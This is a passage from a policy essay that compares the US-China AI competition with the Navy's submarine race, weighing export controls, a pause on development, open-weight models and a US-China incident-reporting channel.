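Amodei rejects a complete pause partly for this reason, but he thinks the American lead is large enough to give up some of it for safety. He would protect the rest by restricting exports of advanced chips, while seeking an agreement with China on AI safety. Thezvi thinks the lead is more secure than Amodei does. If they are right, export controls could give American developers some of the time the Navy had in its slower race. If China can catch up without the restricted chips, each delay will be harder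 to defend.

American AI developers can also lose customers to foreign competitors, which was not a risk for the Navy's submarine program. An American business can download a Chinese open-weight model for free. Congress could require foreign companies that sell AI services in the United States to meet the same standards as American ones, but that rule would be very hard to enforce for weights already on people's computers.

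In September the White House announced a channel for reporting AI incidents to China, a first step that is still far from a common standard. The United States and the Soviet Union never agreed on a common standard for building submarines either, but they could manage without one because a badly built submarine mostly endangered its own crew. A careless developer's AI model could attack computers anywhere, so even the strictest American controls would only partly protect Americans.
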